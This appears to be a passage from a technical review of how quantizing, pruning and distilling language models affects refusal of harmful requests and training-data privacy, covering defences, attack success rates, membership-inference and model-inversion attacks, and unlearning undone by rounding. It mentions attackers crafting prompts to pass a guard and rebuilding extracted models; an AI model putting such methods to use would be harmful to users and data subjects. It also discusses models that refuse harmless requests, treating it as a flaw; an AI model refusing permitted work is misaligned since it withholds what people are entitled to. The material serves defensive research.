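In an appendix, Wee and colleagues wrongly state that the loss without token filtering and with $\alpha = 1$, which is $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}}\|p_Q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pre}}\|p_Q)$, is lowest when the quantized model matches the tuned one. Suppose the tuned model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the pretrained model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The loss is −0.75 if the quantized model matches the tuned one, but −1.95 if it gives 0.99 and 0.01, and it keeps falling without limit as the second probability approaches zero. The proof relies on KL never being negative, but that doesn't stop the subtracted term from growing.

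The gradient shows what goes wrong in training. A model computes a score $z_y$ for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. With a general $\alpha$, the gradient of the unfiltered loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = (1-\alpha)\, p_Q(y) - p_{\text{tuned}}(y) + \alpha\, p_{\text{pre}}(y)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the quantized model's own probability drops out. In the example, training then raises the first score and lowers the second with a constant force of 0.5, however far the model has moved. This fits the experiments, where perplexity without filtering rose from 8.35 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 10.68 at 0.75 and 69,031 at 1. A small $\alpha$ can restore a minimum, but not at the tuned model. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the minimum in the example is at about 0.956 and 0.044.

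With CAQ's filtering, perplexity at $\alpha = 1$ was only 8.43, though the filter doesn't give the loss a lower bound either. With a two-token vocabulary, for example, both terms would cover both tokens and the filter would change nothing. In a real vocabulary the two terms cover different sets of tokens, so the pull and the push no longer cancel everywhere. The filter also limits the push to 500 of about 128,000 tokens, which stops training from lowering the loss by driving the probabilities of thousands of rare tokens towards zero.

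Choosing the pushed tokens by their probability under the pretrained model didn't work, and perplexity reached 210,176. This may be because the two models' most likely tokens are mostly the same, so the terms still nearly cancel.

The frozen weights and short training somewhat limit how far the output can drift, since $T$ can change it only through rounding errors. None of this guarantees stability on another model, so a developer who uses CAQ should watch perplexity during training.

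### Undoing fine-tuning damage during quantization

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data before quantizing it, and the fine-tuning can weaken refusal. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore it.

They start with the original chat model and train a linear classifier for each layer to separate its activations on harmless and harmful prompts. These classifiers were more than 90% accurate in every layer. Quantization of the fine-tuned model then minimises, layer by layer,

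$$(1-y)\, \big\|Wh - \widehat{W}\hat{h}\big\|_2^2 \;+\; y\,\lambda \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(a^\top \hat{h} + b)}\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, $h$ is the layer's activation, hats mark quantized quantities, and $a$ and $b$ come from the classifier. On harmless prompts, the loss keeps the layer's output close to that of the fine-tuned model. On harmful prompts, it moves the activation to the side where the original model's harmful prompts lay. A classifier score of −1 costs 1.31 and a score of +3 only 0.05. As in CAQ, the weights themselves stay frozen. Training adjusts only scaling factors and the limits at which the quantizer clips large weights.

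Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples, after which it fulfilled 44.2% of harmful requests. Q-realign, using 8-bit weights and activations, reduced this to 8.7%, compared with 15.0% for the best competing defence. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 48.3% to 47.8% with Q-realign. It also lowered the rate of fulfilled harmful requests from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. It needed 7 GB of GPU memory for the Llama model and about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

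With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the attack success rate was 13.6% and accuracy was 45.4%. With 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W4A4), the attack success rate fell to 2.9%, the lowest of all, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the replies became incoherent. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports a similar failure in one build of Gemma-7B, which gave no unsafe replies because 99.8% of its replies were invalid. A low attack success rate is therefore evidence of a successful repair only if the model still works.

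These experiments show that a quantization step can include a safety objective, but not how well Q-realign prevents damage from rounding, since the damage came from fine-tuning and most tests used 8 bits. Tan and colleagues also didn't measure false refusals. The loss moves everything on the harmful side of the classifier towards refusal, which may include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

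### Strengthening refusal beforehand

A developer can also try to make refusal less sensitive to small weight changes before quantizing. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, first give the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then 10 steps of zeroth-order optimisation. This estimates a training direction without backpropagation, by comparing the loss at two nearby sets of weights:

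$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v$$

Here $f$ is the safety training loss, $v$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is a small step, unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. On average, $g$ follows the gradient of the loss averaged over random changes around $\theta$. Suppose two sets of weights both have a loss of 0.2, but small random changes raise it to 0.3 on average around one and to 0.9 around the other. Training on the averaged loss favours the first set, while ordinary training treats them as equal. Rounding is also a small change to the weights, so refusal should survive it better with the first set. CACTUS used a similar idea for certified classifiers, but with the loss under the worst change instead of the average loss.

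The developer can limit these steps to the layers where random noise or quantization raises the safety loss most. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B were as follows:

| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Plus zeroth-order steps, all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
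| Plus zeroth-order steps, selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. With 4-bit weights, it lowered the rate by 12 percentage points, while the zeroth-order steps lowered it by another 2.3 points or not at all. The published rates would fit a test of 300 requests, in which case 2.3 points is a difference of seven replies.

Even that gain may not come from greater robustness. The zeroth-order steps on all layers left the attack success rate under random weight noise unchanged at both noise levels in the main comparison, although the method trains against random weight changes. When Liu and colleagues instead used two pruning scores to choose the layers, the attack success rate with 4-bit weights rose to 11.3% and 13.7%. Kaya's artificial rounding errors suggest that the extra steps may have merely changed which weights round up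 or down.

Liu and colleagues also found that ten zeroth-order steps worked better than ten more steps of ordinary training. The same objection applies to this comparison unless the result holds across several random seeds.

The zeroth-order steps add only 152 seconds to the 1,147 seconds of safety training and use about a third of its peak memory. The safety training slightly lowered average accuracy on eleven general tasks, from 67.8% to 66.5%. For a developer who can retrain the original model, extra safety training followed by ordinary quantization is a strong baseline that more complicated methods should have to beat.

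### Repair and joint methods have not met

Wee and colleagues call repair after quantization "fundamentally limited" because it needs additional curated data and mixed precision. The criticism only partly fits Q-resafe, which generates its own preference labels and needs mixed precision only in the version without training. They didn't run Q-resafe, and neither did Tan and colleagues. None of these papers compares a repair method with a joint one on the same model, bit width and test, and there seems to be no such comparison elsewhere. Llama-2-7B-Chat appears in all three, but under different conditions:

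| Method | Format | Test | Without the method | With it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | 4-bit weights | Harmful requests fulfilled | 42.2% | 1.8% | 1.2 GPU hours |
| CAQ | W4A4 | Multiple-choice safety score | 48.9 | 49.7 | 26 minutes |
| Q-realign | 8-bit weights and activations, after harmful fine-tuning | Harmful requests fulfilled | 44.2% | 8.7% | 1.4 GPU hours |

Q-resafe started from a badly damaged build and CAQ from one that had lost about one point, so Q-resafe's large improvement doesn't show that repair is the better strategy. A fair test would compare three approaches on one model in one format, such as Llama-3.1-8B at W4A4: CAQ, OSTQuant followed by DPO, and extra safety training followed by OSTQuant. Each approach should get the same computing time, and the test should count both harmful requests fulfilled and harmless requests refused. It could also include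 CAQ followed by a repair, since a developer can use both.

### Pruned and distilled chat models

Refusal can also be restored after pruning or preserved during it, and the evidence on the side effects of restoring it is clearer for pruning than for quantization. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from small language models and then trained the pruned models to imitate the unpruned ones, a form of distillation. Pruning lowered the refusal rate on unsafe prompts in every model family. The rates ranged from 66% to 97% before pruning and from 29% to 51% after it.

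How much refusal the retraining restored depended on the training text. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety prompts reproduced both behaviors, even with only a million tokens. Retraining on a different mixture, without safety prompts, produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe and 6% of harmless prompts. Distillation can therefore restore refusal with little training data if that data includes safety prompts. The student also learns the teacher's false refusals, however, so a developer should correct an overcautious teacher before distilling from it.

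A pruning rule can also take refusal into account from the start. Wanda, a common method, scores each weight by its size times the size of the inputs it multiplies, so the calibration text affects which weights remain. Suppose Wanda must remove one of two weights, 0.5 and 0.3. If their inputs have sizes 2 and 1 on ordinary text, the scores are 1.0 and 0.3, and Wanda removes the second weight. If the sizes are 1 and 4 on harmful requests, the scores are 0.5 and 1.2, and it removes the first. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares calibration text chosen for safety with text chosen for general performance.

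*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that prunes a model while it runs. When the method detects an adversarial prompt, it keeps the parts of the network that matter for refusal. At a pruning ratio of 30%, all three models tested refused more jailbreak prompts than they did with ordinary dynamic pruning, with refusal rates up to 50% greater for the same computation. However, all the weights must remain available because the pruning changes with each prompt, so the method saves computation but not storage, which is often the tighter limit on a phone.

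*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes a way to harden a model before pruning. During fine-tuning, the method gradually removes the neurons that refusal depends on most, so preference training has to rebuild refusal elsewhere in the network. Across four models, this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%. Those attacks include deliberately removing safety-critical neurons, which is harsher than ordinary pruning in that it targets refusal. Spreading refusal more widely should also help against ordinary pruning, but a developer would need to test that at the intended sparsity.

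### Adding a guard at run time

A guard model can screen prompts without any change to the quantized model. In MOMAT, Li and colleagues use the encoder mentioned earlier to turn each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers. The guard finds the most similar examples in several collections of harmful and harmless prompts, and a small detector combines the similarities into a probability of harm. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the guard retrieves a safe reply template. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the chat model unchanged.

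With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, Llama-2-7B fulfilled 32.5% of the requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and Mistral-7B fulfilled 68.2%. MOMAT reduced both rates to zero. The models still refused 13.3% and 12.7% of harmless requests on similar topics, the same as without MOMAT. A guard that only blocks prompts can't reduce the chat model's own false refusals, so these rates would still exceed the 3% limit in the example specification if the specification's harmless requests were equally close to harmful ones.

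The 0% results are weak evidence of which guard is best, because three other defences also reached 0% on the same Llama model, including SelfReminder, which only adds a safety reminder to the prompt. Attackers who have the encoder and detector can also search for prompts that pass the guard, which is a harder test than a fixed public list of prompts.

Memory is the main obstacle on a phone. The test database held 162,084 examples, which take about 0.66 GB at 32 bits per number. Adding the encoder (0.6 GB) and the example assistant (2.6 GB) would bring the total to nearly 3.9 GB, above the 3.5 GB limit. Storing the database and the encoder at 8 bits would cut the guard to about 0.47 GB and bring the total under the limit.

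Searching the database took about 150 milliseconds per prompt on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, which is tolerable because the search runs only once per prompt rather than for every token. Li and colleagues report a speedup of more than four million times in a circuit simulation of hardware that computes inside its memory. For developers choosing a guard for current phones, the Raspberry Pi figure is the better one to plan with.

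## Combining compression with privacy protection

An attacker who has a model file can test whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In recent tests, most models compressed to 4 to 8 bits leaked almost as much about who was in the data as their originals did. Compression might make the attack harder, because it discards information about the weights, and some of that information comes from individual records. A developer who needs a privacy guarantee has to train with differential privacy, and the order of the steps then affects how strong the guarantee is.

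### Leakage at different bit widths

A membership attack that identifies a few people with near certainty can do harm even if it does no better than chance on everyone else. Researchers therefore fix the share of non-members that the attack may wrongly label as members, often at 0.1% or 1%, and report the share of members it correctly identifies. Random guessing would identify the same 0.1% or 1% of members.

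Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, applied the 0.1% limit to ResNet18 image classifiers. They rounded the weights to 4, 2 and 1.58 bits with three post-training methods (AdaRound, BRECQ and OBC) and left the activations at full precision. A 1.58-bit weight takes one of three values, since $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. They attacked the classifiers with LiRA, using 64 "shadow" models, half of which were trained on any given record. LiRA checks whether the target model's loss on that record is more typical of the shadow models trained on it or of those that weren't.

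On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack found 37.65% of the full-precision model's members. Neither leakage nor accuracy changed much at 4 bits. With AdaRound, the attack found 21.96% of members at 2 bits and 0.31% at 1.58 bits, still three times the rate of guessing. Test accuracy at 1.58 bits was 62.35%, compared with 70.22% for the original. BRECQ kept more accuracy (67.61%), but over 100 runs its models fell into two clusters, one of which leaked much more than the other. Low average leakage therefore doesn't guarantee that the one model a developer ships will leak little.

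Accuracy fell more on Tiny ImageNet, where AdaRound at 1.58 bits scored about 33%, compared with 58% for the original model. Keeping the last layer at 8 bits reduced the loss to 5.6 percentage points. This uses little extra memory because that layer holds only about 1% of the network's weights. Leakage increased, but these models were still more accurate and leaked less than 2-bit models without the 8-bit layer.

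These figures may overstate the protection. Zhang and colleagues mention quantizing only the target model when they describe their test of other architectures. If the shadow models stayed at full precision, their losses would poorly predict those of a 1.58-bit model. An attacker who has the model file knows its format and could quantize the shadow models in the same way, which might recover some of the signal.

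Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, ran a broader test with eight attacks and six quantization methods, and rounded activations as well as weights. Two of the attacks use the model's gradients, which anyone with the file can compute. The stronger of these two had the following average accuracy, where guessing scores 50%:

| Model and data | Full precision | Six 4-bit methods |
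|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 89.0% | 78.5–88.5% |
| MobileNetV2, CINIC-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 79.0% | 55.0–67.7% |
| Five-layer network, Texas (tabular records) | 78.9% | 74.1–78.0% |
| Five-layer network, Location (tabular records) | 80.8% | 71.6–79.7% |

Only MobileNetV2 became much harder to attack at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the ResNet-18 leaked practically as much as at full precision.

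Attackers identified more members when they had access to the model file. At a false-accusation rate of 1%, the best output-only attack found 51.8% of the full-precision ResNet-18's members, while the gradient-based attack, which needs the file, found 82.4%. After ordinary 4-bit rounding, these figures fell to 42.6% and 69.2%. One simpler attack had 85.2% average accuracy but found only 0.74% of members at the same 1% limit, fewer than guessing would. A developer who ran only that attack could conclude that nobody was at serious risk.

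Two-bit rounding left most attacks on the ResNet-18 little better than guessing, but it also made many of the classifiers useless. With two of the methods, accuracy fell to about 1% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on CINIC-10, no better than guessing. The usable 2-bit models in *Bits for Privacy* kept their activations at full precision, which probably explains much of the difference. Fu and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images, so their figures don't show how well the less damaged models would work on users' own images.

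### Why coarse rounding can hide a record

Most membership attacks exploit a network's tendency to be more confident about examples it trained on. Fu and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty on training examples (members) and other examples (non-members). In MobileNetV2, 4-bit rounding made the two distributions overlap much more, while in ResNet-18 they stayed well separated. They conclude that changes in these distributions "fully explain" the effect on privacy. That claim is too strong for a comparison of two models, especially since most of the attacks work directly from the model's outputs.

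Rounding could remove the difference that one training record makes to a weight. Suppose that leaving the record out of training would change the weight from 0.312 to 0.313. On a grid with steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.3, so the rounded weight is the same with or without the record. But a change of 0.001 crosses a rounding boundary about 1% of the time. If leaving out the record shifted ten million weights by that amount, about 100,000 of them would round differently. A coarser grid lowers this number, but it may have to be very coarse before the difference disappears.

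Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2026), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, turn a related idea into a formula. A quantized network can have only finitely many settings of its weights. Let $\bar\theta_1$ be the setting with the lowest expected loss, $\bar\theta_k$ any other setting and $z$ a random record. The indicator is

$$r = \frac{1}{2} \min_{k>1} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\bar\theta_k, z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(\bar\theta_1, z)]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}[\ell(\bar\theta_k, z) - \ell(\bar\theta_1, z)]}$$

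The numerator measures how much worse the other setting is on average, and the denominator measures how much that difference varies between records. If one setting is clearly best, almost any sample of records leads to it, and the finished weights reveal little about whose records were in the sample. If two settings are nearly tied, a few records can determine which one is chosen.

For example, an average gap of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives $r = 0.5 \times 0.0004/0.04 = 0.005$. For a large dataset of $n$ records, the theory limits the best possible attack's advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, to roughly $e^{-rn}$. With 1,000 records, this limit is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. Formats with fewer bits have fewer settings, which tend to lie further apart, so near-ties should be less common.

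Nobody can list every setting of a real network, so Aubinais and colleagues estimate $r$ from rounded checkpoints saved during training. On synthetic data, the indicator's ranking of quantization methods had an average correlation of 0.86 with a ranking based on a trained attack. The indicator needed about 15 training runs to become stable, compared with 150 for the attack. In networks that predict the properties of molecules, using 2 bits or more preserved performance but didn't improve privacy, while using 1.58 bits improved privacy but lowered performance by roughly 10%. The indicator could help a developer rank formats before running attacks that need more computation. It can't guarantee any individual's privacy, because the theorem describes what happens as datasets grow and the estimate covers only the checkpoints.

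### Recovering a person's image

Model inversion attacks try to produce a recognisable image of someone in the training data by searching for an image that the model identifies as that person. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, tested these attacks on models that recognise faces, palmprints and irises. They also designed a method that combines compression with privacy protection. It tunes the rounding to recover accuracy but penalises the model for separating people's features more widely than it did just after the initial rounding. Clear separation may help an attacker home in on one person.

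An attack counted as successful only if both the target model and an independent model recognised the recovered image. On palmprints, an attack that uses the model's confidence scores succeeded for 54% of people with the original model and 26% with the 4-bit version from the joint method. Accuracy fell from 99.01% to 96.55%. Ordinary 4-bit calibration lowered the success rate to 32%, but accuracy was only 60.10%.

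The privacy penalty contributed little to this result. The attack succeeded 28% of the time against a version tuned without it, a difference of one person among the 50 tested. The penalty may have helped more against a second attack, which uses only the predicted label and succeeded 12% of the time with the penalty and 20% without it. The benefit of the joint version also varied with the data and training setting. On irises, the 4-bit joint version lowered the first attack's success rate only from 90.67% to 86.67%. On faces at 3.5 bits, one training setting lowered it from 57.92% to 52.26%, while another raised it to 60.38%.

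These attacks only query the model. Liu and Zhu excluded gradient-based attacks from their main comparison because rounding blocks the gradient. But an attacker who extracts the model from a phone can rebuild a floating-point version, as researchers did with SafetyCore, and use its gradients.

### Pruned models and multiple copies

Two studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions about whether pruning protects against membership inference. *GECKO* (2020) found that aggressive pruning made the attack less accurate, but that retraining the pruned network to restore its accuracy made the attack more accurate than it had been on the original. *Against Membership Inference Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported that its pruning algorithm lowered attack accuracy by up to 13.6% while keeping competitive accuracy on the task. The remaining weights can memorise the same records again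 during retraining, so the result probably depends on how long and how closely the network is fitted to them. Both studies report average attack accuracy, which may understate the risk to the most exposed people.

In *CompLeak*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that heavily pruned models usually leaked less than their originals, while lightly pruned and 8-bit models leaked about as much. The risk was much greater when an attacker had both the original and a compressed copy. On a VGG16 classifier, the attack was 56.7% accurate with the original alone, 52.9% with a copy that had 90% of its weights removed, and 79.9% with both.

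The attack gives the original and pruned models the same record and trains a classifier on the two sets of confidence scores. This works because pruning affects members (records in the training data) and non-members differently. As Li and colleagues removed more weights, the loss on members rose, while the loss on non-members fluctuated. Suppose the original model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for both a member and an easy non-member, and the pruned model gives 0.70 and 0.93. The original model's scores are identical, but the larger drop, from 0.95 to 0.70, suggests that the first record is the member.

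When the attacker didn't have the original model, attacking several compressed copies together also revealed more than attacking one, improving balanced accuracy by 9.7%. The attacker needs data similar to the training set and must know how the developer compressed the model, which a published file often reveals. A developer who releases builds for several phones, or who compresses an already public model, should therefore test the copies together.

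### Forgotten data that returns

Developers sometimes need to remove data after training, for example when a person asks them to delete it. Retraining a large language model without the data is expensive, so they may use machine unlearning, which fine-tunes the model to behave as if it had never seen the data. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding a model's weights can undo this. With unlearning methods that tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

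One test removed the Harry Potter novels. The scores below measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matched the real text, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |

A developer who tested only the full-precision or 8-bit version would have concluded that unlearning had worked. Quantizing with AWQ or GPTQ didn't prevent the problem. In a similar test on news articles, models quantized to 4 bits with either method reproduced about as much text as a 4-bit model that had never undergone unlearning.

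The likely cause is that rounding erases small updates, as described earlier. Unlearning changes the weights very little, since larger changes would damage other abilities. *QUAIL* (2026), which proposes quantization-aware unlearning, gives the same explanation. On a 4-bit grid with steps of 0.1, an update of 0.002 changes the rounded value of only about 2% of weights. With 8 bits over the same range, the steps are a sixteenth as large and about 32% change. The rounded weights that do change move by a whole step, so rounding doesn't exactly reverse unlearning, but in these tests the quantized model ended up close to a quantized copy of the original.

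Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with larger updates, confined to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted text. With one unlearning method, this reduced the 4-bit score on the novels from 66.0 to 0.0, but it also lowered the score for related knowledge the model was meant to keep, from 53.2 to 43.2. With another method, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1% to 0.2% even before the weights were rounded. The fix was also highly sensitive to its settings. The retrained model kept its low score at 4 bits without the fix. Retraining before compression is therefore safer when deletion matters.

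### Private training and what can follow it

The leakage tests above show only what particular attacks achieved. Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that nobody has invented. The usual definition for neural networks adds a small allowance, $\delta$, to the basic form given earlier:

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one person's data, and $S$ is any set of possible models. Developers choose a very small $\delta$, often at most about one divided by the number of records.

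The standard training algorithm is DP-SGD, a modified version of stochastic gradient descent. For each batch of $B$ examples, it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left\{1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right\} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I) \right)$$

With $C = 1$, the algorithm scales a gradient of length 5 down to length 1, so even an unusual record can't change the sum by more than 1. The noise makes it hard to tell whether the record was there. A larger $\sigma$ gives a smaller $\epsilon$ but makes the trained model less accurate. Each training step adds to the privacy loss, and accounting software tracks the total.

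By the post-processing rule, the guarantee still holds after compression that doesn't use the private data again. To prove this, let $F$ be a compression step that uses only the trained model. The compressed model $F(A(D))$ falls in a set $R$ exactly when $A(D)$ falls in the set of models that $F$ turns into members of $R$. The inequality above holds for that second set, so it holds for the compressed model with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. If $F$ involves random choices, the argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices.

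The rule also covers any number of copies taken together. If a developer trains one model privately and makes ten builds from it without using the private data again, the same limit applies to an attacker who has the original and all ten builds. CompLeak's combined attack can do better than an attack on one copy, but it can't exceed that limit.

Whether a particular step qualifies depends on the data it uses:

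| Step after private training | Uses private records? | Further privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest, or deleting the smallest weights | No | None |
| GPTQ or AWQ with public calibration text | No | None |
| Calibration on private records | Yes | Needs its own private procedure |
| Retraining or distillation on private records | Yes | Needs part of the budget |
| Choosing a build by its accuracy on private test records | Yes | Needs a private selection method to protect those records |

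Calibration is an easily overlooked privacy risk. In *Bits for Privacy*, Zhang and colleagues calibrated their models on 1,024 training images. That was reasonable for their experiment, but doing the same after private training would break the privacy guarantee, even without ordinary retraining.

### Working out the privacy budget

Suppose a developer trains a large teacher with $\epsilon = 4$ and then trains a small student on the same private records, also with $\epsilon = 4$. Under basic composition, the epsilons add up to 8, because the two steps together can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^4 \times e^4 = e^8$. The deltas add up too. If the developer instead distils the teacher on public text, the distillation is post-processing, so the total stays at 4.

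Raising $\epsilon$ from 4 to 8 makes the privacy guarantee much weaker. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most $e^4 \times 0.1\%$, or about 5.5%, of members when $\epsilon = 4$. At $\epsilon = 8$, that limit rises to more than 99.9%, though an actual attack might find far fewer. A developer who wants to use private data twice and keep the total at 4 could give each step $\epsilon = 2$, which requires more noise in both. More exact accounting methods usually give a total somewhat below the simple sum, but a second use of the data still weakens the guarantee.

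The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether it covers all of a user's data or only a single record, and studies differ on this. If a person wrote ten reviews and the guarantee of $\epsilon = 2$ covers one review, the basic bound for that person is $10 \times 2 = 20$, which is practically no protection. The privacy row in the example specification should therefore state that $\epsilon \le 2$ covers all of a person's data.

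### Private pruning and distillation

Mireshghallah, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Model Compression*, tested several ways to halve BERT, an older language model, with a total $\epsilon$ below 4.25. They started from a model pretrained on public text and treated only the fine-tuning data as private. These are the average accuracies on four language tasks:

| Model | Procedure | Average accuracy |
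|---|---|---|
| Full BERT, 12 layers | Private fine-tuning | 85.2% |
| DistilBERT, 6 layers | Distillation on public text, then private fine-tuning | 81.9% |
| 6 layers copied from BERT | Private fine-tuning without a teacher | 80.0% |
| 6 layers copied from BERT | Private distillation from a private teacher | 80.3% |
| 6 layers left after pruning | Layer pruning during private training | 81.0% |
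| 12 layers, half the weights removed | Unstructured pruning during private training | 83.5% |

The private teacher improved the student by only 0.3 points, and distillation lowered DistilBERT's accuracy from 81.9% to 81.5%. A teacher trained without privacy raised the copied student's accuracy to 81.1%, but that student has no privacy guarantee. Using privacy budget to train a teacher was therefore hardly worthwhile for these classification tasks.

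Pruning during private training is the nearest equivalent to joint optimisation here. After each round of DP-SGD, the unstructured method removes some of the smallest weights and resets the others to their public starting values. Even the early rounds need privacy protection, because which weights survive depends on the private data and can reveal something about the records. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore used DP-SGD in every round and divided the privacy budget equally between the rounds.

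Among the six-layer models, compressing first worked best, and DistilBERT scored 0.9 points higher than the privately pruned version. However, pruning avoids the compute-intensive pretraining on public text that DistilBERT required. The unstructured version scored 1.6 points higher than DistilBERT, but ordinary phone processors gain little speed from scattered zeros. The main comparison also lacks two simple sequential baselines for the unstructured version, which are pruning BERT on public data before private fine-tuning and deleting the smallest weights of the finished private model. Without them, we can't tell how much of the 83.5% comes from combining the steps and how much from keeping all twelve layers.

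### Distillation through synthetic text

Distilling on public data works only if that data resembles the private task. Flemings and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Text Generation*, avoid this problem by having the private teacher write the data. Their method, DistilDP, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the teacher on private text with DP-SGD, using the whole budget.
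2. Prompt the teacher with short labels, such as a business type and a star rating, and have it write several hundred thousand new examples.
3. Train the student on those examples with ordinary, noise-free training, to match both the words and the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

Steps 2 and 3 never touch the private text, so they count as post-processing. Flemings and Annavaram used GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) as the teacher and DistilGPT2 (82 million) as the student. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better:

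| Student's training | Total $\epsilon$ | Yelp reviews | Patent abstracts | DBpedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private data | 0 | 65.46 | 57.42 | 83.00 |
| DP-SGD, no teacher | 2 | 48.12 | 41.80 | 60.81 |
| Private teacher and private student, $\epsilon = 1$ each | 2 | 46.16 | 41.20 | 59.85 |
| Synthetic text only | 2 | 61.84 | 49.26 | 59.87 |
| DistilDP | 2 | 44.15 | 32.43 | 49.11 |

DistilDP did best on all three datasets, by about 9 points or more on two of them. Much of the gain came from the teacher's probabilities, since training on the synthetic words alone did worse than DP-SGD on two datasets. The probabilities give more information than a single word because they also show which other words the teacher assigned high probability.

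The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the exact distribution of the labels, because the method copies them directly from the private dataset. Flemings and Annavaram accept this as a small loss, which seems reasonable for star ratings but would be riskier for labels such as rare diagnoses. Their definition of privacy also covers one record at a time, so it protects people who write many reviews less well.

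### Whether to shrink the model before private training

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, so the norm of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. GPT2-Large has about 9.4 times as many parameters as DistilGPT2, so its noise would have about three times the norm at the same $\sigma$ and $C$. The clipping limit for each record doesn't grow with the model. This suggests that a smaller model should lose less of the useful signal.

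In these experiments, larger models nevertheless performed better with private training. On the patent abstracts at $\epsilon = 2$, DistilGPT2 reached a perplexity of 41.80 and the larger GPT2 reached 31.41. GPT2-Large reached 21.91 even with the stricter $\epsilon = 1$. Full BERT beat DistilBERT by 3.3 points at the same privacy level. The larger models probably started with more useful knowledge from pretraining, and much of the extra noise may fall in directions that hardly affect the loss. Some of their lead would also exist without private training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of noise.

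A developer can reduce the noise without shrinking the model by freezing its weights and privately training only a small adapter. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a 10-million-parameter adapter, the noise vector would be about 17 times shorter at the same settings. The frozen weights can already be in their final 4-bit format, so private training can adjust the adapter to the rounding. The developer then compresses first and defends second, and avoids running DP-SGD on all the weights. A distilled student may still be better when the full model is too slow for the phone even at 4 bits.

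### Private models from the start

The BERT and GPT2 experiments applied differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which left the pretraining data unprotected. *VaultGemma* (2025) addresses this gap with an openly released 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, on the same data mixture as its Gemma 2 models. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model of this size would take roughly 0.6 GB. Under the post-processing rule, a developer could quantize it with public calibration text without weakening the privacy guarantee. Fine-tuning it on new private records would still require a separate privacy budget for them.

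The model is less capable than comparable non-private ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text that three small models wrote about different topics:

| Topic | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Topics from the pretraining set | 22.0% | 26.6% | 17.6% |

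VaultGemma scored 5 to 11 points below Gemma 3 and generally above GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019. Privacy may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma shares its data with Gemma 2, an older generation. A gap of this size would be hard to accept in an assistant that answers factual questions. It may matter less for a narrow task such as sorting messages, but a developer would have to measure that on the task.

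### Joint and sequential private quantization

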